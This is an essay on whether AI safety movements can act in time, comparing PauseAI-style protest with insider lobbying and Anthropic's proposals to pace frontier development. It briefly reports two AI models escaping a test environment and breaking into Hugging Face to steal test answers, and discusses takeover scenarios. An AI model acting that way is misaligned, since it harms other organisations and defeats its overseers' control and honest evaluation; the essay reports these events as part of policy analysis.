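# Can social movements work in time to influence advanced AI?

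## The argument that movements are too slow for AI

A social movement is many people and groups acting together over time, largely outside government, to change policy, behaviour or norms. Abolitionists, suffragettes and opponents of nuclear power all built social movements. Since 2023, a much smaller one has grown around AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Its members mostly want governments to restrict or halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people who share their fears object that movements take too long.

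Tobacco and climate are the usual comparisons. The US Surgeon General reported on smoking and health in 1964. Thirty-four years later, in 1998, the big cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which made them pay the states and limit their marketing. Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026) credits a mix of lawsuits, health campaigns, journalism and international agreements that worked "albeit slowly". Climate diplomats held their first world conference in 1979, and even a hopeful account, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, describes the work as unfinished.

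### How movements try to change things

Movements that use a norm-shifting strategy try to change what people regard as acceptable, expecting law and business practice to follow. California's tobacco programme is the model case. Graff and Ackerman (2009), in *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*, quote its goal as a setting where tobacco is "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible". Laws also influence norms, since a smoking ban reflects a norm and people also learn the norm from the ban.

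An incremental strategy is a series of small wins, often local ones, that build towards a large one. For example, Californian shops were ignoring the state's ban on selling tobacco to minors, and the police had other priorities. So lawyers in the state programme drafted a model ordinance under which a town could license tobacco retailers, charge them a fee that paid for undercover checks, and revoke the licence of any shop that broke the rules. This didn't require a national win, but people had to win in each community separately, and Graff and Ackerman counted 53 that had adopted a version. In a sample of 13 of these communities, the rate of sales to minors fell by an average of 68%.

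For AI, norm-shifting would mean making the race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks) look reckless to ordinary people, as smoking beside a child does now. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says campaigners should go to town halls, unions and churches and talk to people as equals. An incremental campaign would start with modest duties, such as reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers, and build on each to get stricter ones.

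Campaigners also differ in whom they press. Insider advocacy works through officials, experts and company staff, while outsider advocacy works through public pressure, such as protests, mass letters and election campaigns. Most attempts at influence combine the two, as Green observes in *Activism in Practice*, though insiders and outsiders often get on badly. Insider work is easy to overlook in AI policy. *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says that 70% of the organisation's work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for one policymaker. The essay also concedes that such access can be lost in an election, whereas work through legislatures and public pressure is slower but lasts longer. If that is right, outsider work gives up some speed for durability, and comparing the two on speed alone leaves out that advantage.

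### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Changing norms and laws through a social movement takes decades.
2. AI leaves years.
3. A result that comes after those years is worth little.
4. So a movement that works this way will fail to make advanced AI safer.

Some campaigners find this argument persuasive. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, calls the struggle of public and experts against companies and governments "AT BEST slow going", and adds, "We likely do not have time for slow going." *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published by the news site Transformer in late 2025, applies the same reasoning to British abolitionism. Abolitionists needed two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery, which is too slow for anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence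 (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area) is imminent.

The argument depends on two lengths of time. Time needed is the number of years from a campaign's organised start to the result it seeks. Time available is the number of years until AI, or the politics around it, reaches a point after which that result would come too late. The strategy can work only if time needed is shorter than time available.

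A movement has to go through several stages before it has an effect, and people tend to forget some of them when estimating the time needed. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, added up the stages for a local group that recruits AI safety researchers: two years to develop good programmes, two to scale them up, five to run them, five for members to become capable researchers, and five of useful research, for a total of nineteen. The figure doesn't apply to a protest movement, which doesn't need to train scientists. Even for researchers it overstates the wait, because the first recruits would be producing work well before year nineteen. But the same sum is worth doing for any campaign, and it's uncomfortable for a movement that began in 2023 and has already used three years.

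Movements may have less time than they appear to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before any visible takeover. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can overcome the political opposition to slowing down.

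A commenter replied that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, how late you can stop a falling ball depends on how strong your net is. Kokotajlo accepted the point. It implies that movements have more time to win some demands than others. A rule about how companies train models has to take effect before someone trains a dangerous model, while a rule about which decisions a hospital or an army may hand to AI could still do good years afterwards.

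This also casts doubt on the third premise, that late results are worth little. A climate campaigner recalls in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) that people came to see the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C as the point past which all was lost, though the science described many separate thresholds. When warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C, the movement had to explain in a hurry that it hadn't lost and that every fraction of a degree mattered. A late law would still prevent some of the harm if AI does its damage gradually, but none if the danger is one uncontrolled superintelligence. The argument's strength depends largely on which of these is closer to the truth, and its proponents seldom say which they have in mind.

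People can also accept these premises and disagree about what to do. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, accepts most of them in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025). It says that climate activism took decades to reach its defining moment, and that by the time AI's risks are fully visible, it may be too late to act. Its researchers conclude that an AI safety movement should form quickly.

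### Lateness, rigidity and reversal

"Too slow" often covers three complaints: the campaign ends too late, its demand goes out of date, or opponents undo its wins. Each can be true without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

The complaint about lateness, set out in the premises above, is that a campaign asks for the right thing but gets it too late to help. The only solutions are to shorten the time needed or lengthen the time available.

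A demand can go out of date even if the campaign is quick. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives two examples of demands a movement could have formed around. One is a pause at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. A pause would halt the development of more capable frontier AI until stated safety conditions are met. The other is a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, in this case 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Leicht thinks either demand would have been basically unworkable by September 2025. Developers had shifted part of their computing from training models to running them, so a limit on training covered less of what made models capable, and Chinese models had become more competitive. These changes affected how government could influence AI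 development. A few dozen experts can change their request when that happens, but Leicht doubts that a crowd can, because supporters who have marched for one demand tend to experience a new one as betrayal. Making the campaign faster would help only a little. It also needs a demand that stays workable as AI changes, or members who will accept a new one.

A win can also come in time, ask for something sensible, and then be reversed. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required some transparency from AI developers, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and Transformer reported that by the end of 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay it. These are awkward examples for critics of movements, because both had been successes of the insider strategy. Da Rui and Fournes, leaders of PauseAI, the best-known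 protest group in the field, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that good policy needs an organised constituency both to pass and to survive afterwards. By this they mean voters whose shared concern is visible to politicians and likely to affect how they vote. On this view, the risk of reversal is a reason to build a movement, however long it takes.

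### What would count as success

Time needed also depends on the result a campaign is after, and people in this debate have at least four different results in mind.

The most ambitious goal is a treaty. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* asks the world to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control, and da Rui and Fournes want a binding international agreement with inspections and a standing body to enforce it. They say this requires political will in several major powers at once and a technical framework that is ready to use. Climate diplomats took 18 years to get from their first world conference to the Kyoto Protocol, so anyone who equates success with a treaty will find the first premise easy to believe.

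A single legislature can pass a binding national law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Bills with the same aim had already appeared in the US and the UK (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and a national ban wouldn't bind developers abroad. Still, a legislature can act within a year or two once a majority wants to, and a campaign can aim at a particular election.

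Companies can change their conduct even faster. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to support drone warfare, and the company backed out within months. Some AI safety activists have followed them in targeting companies. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, addressed the company and made no demand of the government. But giving up one contract, as Google did, is a much smaller concession than stopping work on a main product while rivals carry on.

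Delay differs from the other three because it gives a movement more time. Suppose a treaty takes ten years to win and only seven remain before advanced AI arrives. A movement that aims only at the treaty fails. If it first wins a four-year delay, it has eleven years and may succeed. Da Rui and Fournes defend the pause on roughly these grounds, as the available measure that most directly adds time. But a useful delay might be nearly as hard to win as the treaty, particularly if it has to hold in every country that could build frontier AI.

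### From private advice to public campaigns

Until about 2023 AI safety advocacy was mostly insider work. Its practitioners took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with real results, among them the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and the founding of the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models. Four organisations have since carried the subject to a wider public:

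- PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, now organises volunteers in more than 15 countries to demand a pause.
- ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, and its staff have briefed more than 140 UK lawmakers.
- The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
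- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that long worked on the theory of controlling advanced AI, has turned to policy and public warnings, and its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

The labels are approximate. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in private meetings and also campaigns in public, so it does both kinds of advocacy at once.

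Leicht, who opposed the turn to the public, gave a fair account of why it happened. Some advocates thought people already cared about AI safety and needed a channel for it, while others thought people ought to care and needed persuading. A third group had concluded that elite persuasion had achieved all it could against industry lobbying and an unfriendly administration in Washington. The lobbying was growing quickly, and in August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry.

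For a long time very few people came to protests about AI's risks. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of two people at the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) calls this the largest protest until then that dealt only with AI's risks, and half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. In September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Far fewer marched in London on 21 November, about 1,000 according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes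 marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and "hundreds" according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

Opinion inside the field moved too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the CeSIA co-founder, reports that AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The co-founder warns that anyone who runs a think tank doing this work has an interest in saying it is a priority. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that a broader base might be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

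In the United States, the movement's broader base came partly from groups that had built their memberships on other causes. Activists held a nationwide protest on 20 October 2026 for a freeze on rapid AI development, including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call to join from the organisers, Irreplaceable, lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

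## The view that a mass movement is too slow and too rigid

One campaigner called the struggle slow going at best, and governments are a bigger worry than companies. People who campaign against an industry usually hope to get the government on their side, as Californian anti-smoking campaigners did. If the government also wants AI to advance faster, campaigners have to persuade it otherwise before they can influence the industry, and perhaps do the same in other countries. That can add years before anyone drafts a law.

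### Too late to start

Leong calculated that recruiting and training safety researchers takes nineteen years, to persuade people to begin at once. Many readers replied that it might already be too late, so Leong added a note calling their view plausible. One commenter, Thomas Woodside, wrote that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter, and that if it was ten years away, the work had perhaps "almost run its course". Four and a half years have passed since that exchange in June 2022.

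Woodside applied the argument only to undergraduates, and thought that talking to executives, policymakers and established researchers had a different timeline. A mass movement does not need to train scientists, but it does need to find organisers and money in advance, and Leong's calculation gives little idea of how long that takes.

Leong also had a reason to keep doing slow work. Leong put the chance of short timelines between 25% and 70%, and suggested that most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in the cases where AI comes later. If a campaign would fail under short timelines whatever anyone did, campaigners shouldn't base their plans on them. This is a fairly strong reply, but a campaigner who accepts it gives up on the futures that many people in the field now think most likely.

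### Why Leicht expects a movement to go astray

Leicht's objection would hold even if a movement could grow overnight. It starts from how little anyone knows about which AI policies are useful. Companies keep changing how they build their most capable systems, and this changes the policy levers, the means by which government can affect AI development, such as licensing rules, testing duties and export controls. Leicht cites the shift away from training, the progress of Chinese models, and changes in how much capability comes from the first long round of training rather than later refinement. Any of these can make a sensible rule useless.

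People in a movement commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and they judge their progress by whether they get what they demanded. Leicht's example is the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. It united people who disliked the EU for very different reasons behind a single policy, and it won. But nobody managed to move those supporters to another cause, and the UK Independence Party did badly in the years after the referendum.

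Leicht thinks AI safety has no demand that simple. Its experts have mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, that few people will march for. Transformer made a similar complaint about protests with hedged demands, such as "CEOs should commit to pause AI development if everyone else ...". It concluded that the field should have built a broad coalition before sounding the alarm, whereas Leicht concluded that the field shouldn't try to build one at all.

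Road safety campaigners could tell from the number of road deaths whether they were succeeding. This let them shift their demands from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and everyone could see why. Nobody can track the risk of extinction from AI in this way. Some apparent wins could even make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally.

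Leicht expects such a movement either to keep fighting for a demand that no longer helps or to be taken over by people with other priorities. Many supporters would join because they worry about jobs, the environment or inequality, or because they dislike big technology companies. These causes offer simpler stories and more obvious things to do, particularly in the run-up to the 2028 US election, which Leicht expects to be populist. The freeze protests of October 2026 had many partners from other causes, which made a takeover possible. The organisers' main demand was still a freeze on AI development, but a single day of protest is little evidence that it will remain so.

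Leicht thinks that if a movement voiced general support for AI safety and left the details to experts, politicians would recognize that voters weren't asking for any particular law. An expert who wants a specific law has to persuade politicians that voters will reward them for passing it. If voters have only said that they want AI regulated, a politician can satisfy them with some other rule that does nothing about the serious risks.

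A badly run movement could also hurt the experts. Senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because, on Leicht's reading, the public opposition looked genuine. Politicians treat a few thousand committed voters as a sign of wider public opinion, and Leicht expects them to stop once they learn that a funder organized those voters. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when people see the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that people would see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors are likely to fund both.

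Leicht would rather have many small groups, each speaking for people with one clear stake in AI. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on legislation about child sexual abuse material. Other groups could organise workers around labour rules or artists around copyright. A group with one narrow aim is hard to capture, and its mistakes don't discredit safety researchers. But it's unclear how this leads to any limit on frontier AI. Artists who win a copyright law have little reason to stay for a fight about superintelligence, and Leicht makes the same point about Leave voters. PauseAI's leaders would add that a law on frontier AI won't last without organised voters to defend it.

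### Two demands, some years on

Leicht reasons mostly from how movements tend to behave and gives few cases, so it's worth looking at what happened to the two demands Leicht names.

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that companies carried on, and their current systems are substantially more powerful than GPT-4. Halting at that level today would require companies to undo more than three years of work.

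The letter's wording went out of date, but the idea behind it gained supporters, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the time. He compared trying to solve alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) with that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn so much from current models. If he is right, the letter came too early, whereas critics of movements usually warn that they act too late.

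The institute also changed its demand. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Because this demand sets conditions and doesn't name a model, a new release can't make it obsolete. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, is even less likely to become outdated, but it proposes no policy that a legislator could vote on. Neither case shows whether members of a mass movement would feel betrayed by a change of demand, because signing a letter takes a minute and requires little commitment.

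The compute threshold is harder for Leicht to explain. In June 2026, nine months after Leicht called a demand along the lines of 10^25 FLOP unworkable, Anthropic proposed federal rules with that same threshold in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The rules would apply to a model only if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

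As computing gets cheaper, smaller and smaller developers will cross a fixed threshold, but the money tests exempt them. Anthropic's proposal also uses the threshold only to decide which models need testing, and evaluators then judge how dangerous each one is. A cap on training would need the threshold itself to mark where AI becomes too dangerous to build. A number can be too crude for setting a cap and still good enough for choosing which models to test, so Leicht may be right about the demand and wrong about the threshold. The rules would still miss a dangerous model that a small company built, or one that needed less computing. The proposal comes from a company that would have to obey it, which shows that people who build frontier models consider the number usable, but nobody has yet enforced it in this form.

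Laws can be as rigid as mass movements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay published with the proposal, Amodei describes the same problem inside Anthropic. When the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, whether experts or protesters asked for the law.

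### Whether insiders are faster

If a movement is too slow, the alternative is to rely on people who already have access to lawmakers. Few have more access than Amodei, who gave the US Senate written testimony on AI in July 2023. Yet Amodei's June 2026 essay is largely a complaint about delay. Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, and writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act.

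For most of that time, Amodei says, Anthropic and other safety advocates asked for little because nothing more seemed possible. They wanted transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. They got some of this, including transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. Amodei now thinks these fall short and wants AI regulated as the US regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI, which could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

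Anthropic's proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Quartz reported that President Trump's executive order asked companies only for voluntary access to models before release. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Leicht fears that politicians will dismiss a movement as the creation of its funders, and a company that drafts rules for its own industry invites similar suspicion.

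Amodei did think that Congress might now move faster than usual, and gave three reasons: clear evidence of AI's risks, its early economic effects, and "a remarkable public backlash" against leaving it unregulated. Together these had opened a policy window, a short period in which a politically impossible change becomes possible. So by Amodei's account, the insiders' best chance so far depended partly on public pressure.

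A month later, staff of the leading AI companies made their own attempt in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

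The signatories asked for government help because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy work at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, with a third party to check that everyone complied. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called their open letter the most important in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

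The statement reached officials quickly. The day after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led this cause before company founders and chief scientists took it up. Association with protesters evidently hadn't made the idea untouchable, which Leicht had feared might happen. But the signatories wrote "pace" and avoided "pause", so they may have been keeping the distance from protesters that Leicht says moderates need.

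Within months of the statement, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and later issued an accord that encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It isn't clear that the statement led to either measure, since the Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed officials. The administration could already act faster than any petition. In the two months before the statement, according to Nolan, it restricted several new models under few clear rules, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. An executive branch can stop a model without waiting for a movement or for Congress, but it can also restore access weeks later, as happened here.

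### From a draft bill to a proposed speed limit

In September Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

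The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wanted companies to go further without waiting for governments. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that month, they called on all frontier companies to agree on a shared pace immediately. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that members of Congress responded to Amodei's essay by calling for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

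Anthropic had also pitched a confidential draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The three versions differ on when the government could stop a model, how to handle AI that improves AI, and preemption, where a federal law stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject.

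| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public, including from models in training or in use only inside a company |
| AI that improves AI | One of four risks to test for | Not among the reported grounds for blocking | A waiting period before companies use a much stronger model to build its successors |
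| State laws | Preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong, and only on the safety functions it covers | Preemption of some state AI laws | States free to go further in most areas |

Leicht said that experts can change what they ask for quickly, and Anthropic did so twice in under six months. But the rigidity that Leicht dislikes in movements can also stop their leaders from quietly settling for less. The October draft required a risk to be imminent, which may be hard to show for a model that could escape its developer's control months later. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill represented the June proposals. Nobody had marched for the June wording, so no movement was watching for changes to it, and the public learned about the October version from a leak.

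The November principles are the closest any head of a frontier company has come to proposing a legal limit on the pace of AI development. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Companies would also assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

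*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones.

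The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for the second offer. If six more generations of models separate the present from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would give humanity 84 more days. Amodei proposed that the law should require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first. Over six generations, that would add roughly a year to a year and a half, about as much time as Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait that long unless its competitors must do so too, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world ought to stop whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

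Other safety experts warned that development under Amodei's plan would still be dangerously fast. Representative Greg Casar is working with Senator Sanders to promote a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Insiders have moved quickly on changes that a company could make alone. They have made no more progress than the protesters on binding federal law, even though Amodei was advising the Senate the year PauseAI began. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan,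 was more hopeful and thought Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate.

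## The view that a movement must be built before it is needed

PauseAI's leaders argue that years of private briefings have produced so little binding law because the many politicians who accept the case for restricting AI lose nothing by ignoring it. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and her constituents never write to her about AI.

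In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer described an early meeting at which a politician's staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys found that most people were worried about it. Both are anecdotes, and a politician who asks for more public support may be declining politely. Still, the Australian case suggests that widespread worry can fail to reach a politician's office.

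### What organised voters change

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians with fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does too can blame the market and keep their clients, but one who loses money alone goes broke. Similarly, a politician who warns about AI before colleagues do takes that risk alone. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a visible constituency reduces the risk, because joining an established movement is safer than speaking up alone.

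Experts make the case, so the constituency doesn't have to argue well. Letters from voters show how many people care enough to write and might remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI now has a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. This makes it easier to generate large numbers of emails, but an email that takes so little effort is weaker evidence that the sender will vote on the issue.

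A commenter from CeSIA replied to da Rui and Fournes that politicians may not need this pressure, since the US government had restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable when no visible constituency was asking it to. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without such pressure, but argued that a lasting, internationally coordinated pause would require it, because the pause would go against a powerful industry and governments' wish to lead in AI.

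The narrower claim is more plausible but much harder to test, because no government has agreed to a pause of that kind, with or without a constituency. The nearest precedent, human cloning, counts against the claim. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments reached moratoria on cloning that had no strong constituency behind them, but they answer that companies and states have far more to gain from AI than anyone had from cloning.

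### Waiting for the whirlwind

People who hold this view think a pause requires five conditions: voters who visibly want it, agreement among experts and other elites that it is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework that is ready to use, and an organisation that can turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI works on building public demand, creating political will across countries and preparing to respond to such an event. It leaves persuading elites and drafting treaties mostly to scientists and policy groups.

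Da Rui and Fournes want to build the movement now so that it is ready when it is needed. They borrow an idea from Mark and Paul Engler, whose 2016 book *This Is an Uprising* describes a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event draws in far more people than a cause's regular supporters and opens a policy window. Da Rui and Fournes hold that only a movement "already built and waiting" can use such a moment. An organisation that starts recruiting after the event will still be training its first organisers when public attention moves on. The event might be a catastrophe, so a movement that depends on one could get its chance only after many people have died, or might never get it.

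PauseAI has tried to anticipate these moments. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, PauseAI told supporters that the coming weeks might be the biggest moment for awareness of extinction risk since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. By mid-2026 it had built a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the broadcast helped them understand the news and explain it to others, which is useful but far from a whirlwind.

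Political will in the major powers may be the hardest condition for PauseAI to meet. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. One reader who thought the group's strategy close to the best available gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. An Australian organiser answered that Australia trades heavily with China and has fairly good relations with the United States, so it can press both.

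PauseAI also describes a route that needs fewer governments. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too. ASML is Dutch, so a European campaign could pressure it. But cutting off new chips would leave the existing ones running, and any company that stopped would give up its main business.

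### How a small group is supposed to become a large one

PauseAI tries to grow mainly by having organisers train other organisers. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach the people around them and help the best become leaders, so that growth doesn't depend on how many staff the central office can hire. Da Rui and Fournes cite Ella Baker, who built parts of the US civil rights movement this way, and the political scientist Hahrie Han, whose 2014 book found that groups build longer-lasting power when they develop their members' abilities rather than only turning them out for single events.

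PauseAI's experience gives this view some support. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended its training conference in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian chapter, and others had begun a project to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. Such growth is also fragile, and in the early years some local groups ended because one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

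PauseAI relies on personal ties to recruit. The most interesting evidence is sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and some applicants withdrew. McAdam compared them with the applicants who went. Both groups had believed in the cause enough to apply. Those who went differed mainly in having ties to other participants and earlier experience of organising, rather than in the strength of their conviction.

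The design provides little evidence about why people apply in the first place, and conviction may matter a great deal at that stage. Volunteering in Mississippi also demanded much more than joining a Saturday march in London does. Da Rui and Fournes accept that easy actions can spread among people who barely know each other, and apply the finding mainly to people who take on demanding roles.

McAdam found in later work with Ronnelle Paulsen that social ties can also discourage people from taking part. Someone may have a friend in the movement and ten colleagues who find the subject embarrassing, and whether they join depends on the balance of these ties. PauseAI therefore tries to look respectable and wants its local groups to be places where worrying about AI is normal.

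On this view, private concern will also become public. People who think their view is unpopular keep it to themselves, so each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Da Rui and Fournes call this a preference cascade but offer no study of one. The research they do cite suggests a slower process. In the sociologist Damon Centola's work on "complex contagion", people take a costly or controversial stance only after several contacts they trust have done so. A viral news story can make millions aware of a risk, but on this account it won't get many of them to campaign.

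Leicht's worry that the movement could be taken over becomes more pressing as it grows. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. PauseAI's answer is a federation in which chapters run their own work but agree to shared positions, and the central group can revoke their licence to use the name. This would stop a chapter from changing its demands while still calling itself PauseAI, but its members could still leave to start another group.

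Da Rui and Fournes also say that the pause is only a means to an end and that they would back a better measure if one emerged. Changing its demand would be awkward for a group that has it in its name. But Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK sees the name as an advantage because it commits the group to a strong position when weakening that position would bring short-term rewards.

### Three years on $600,000

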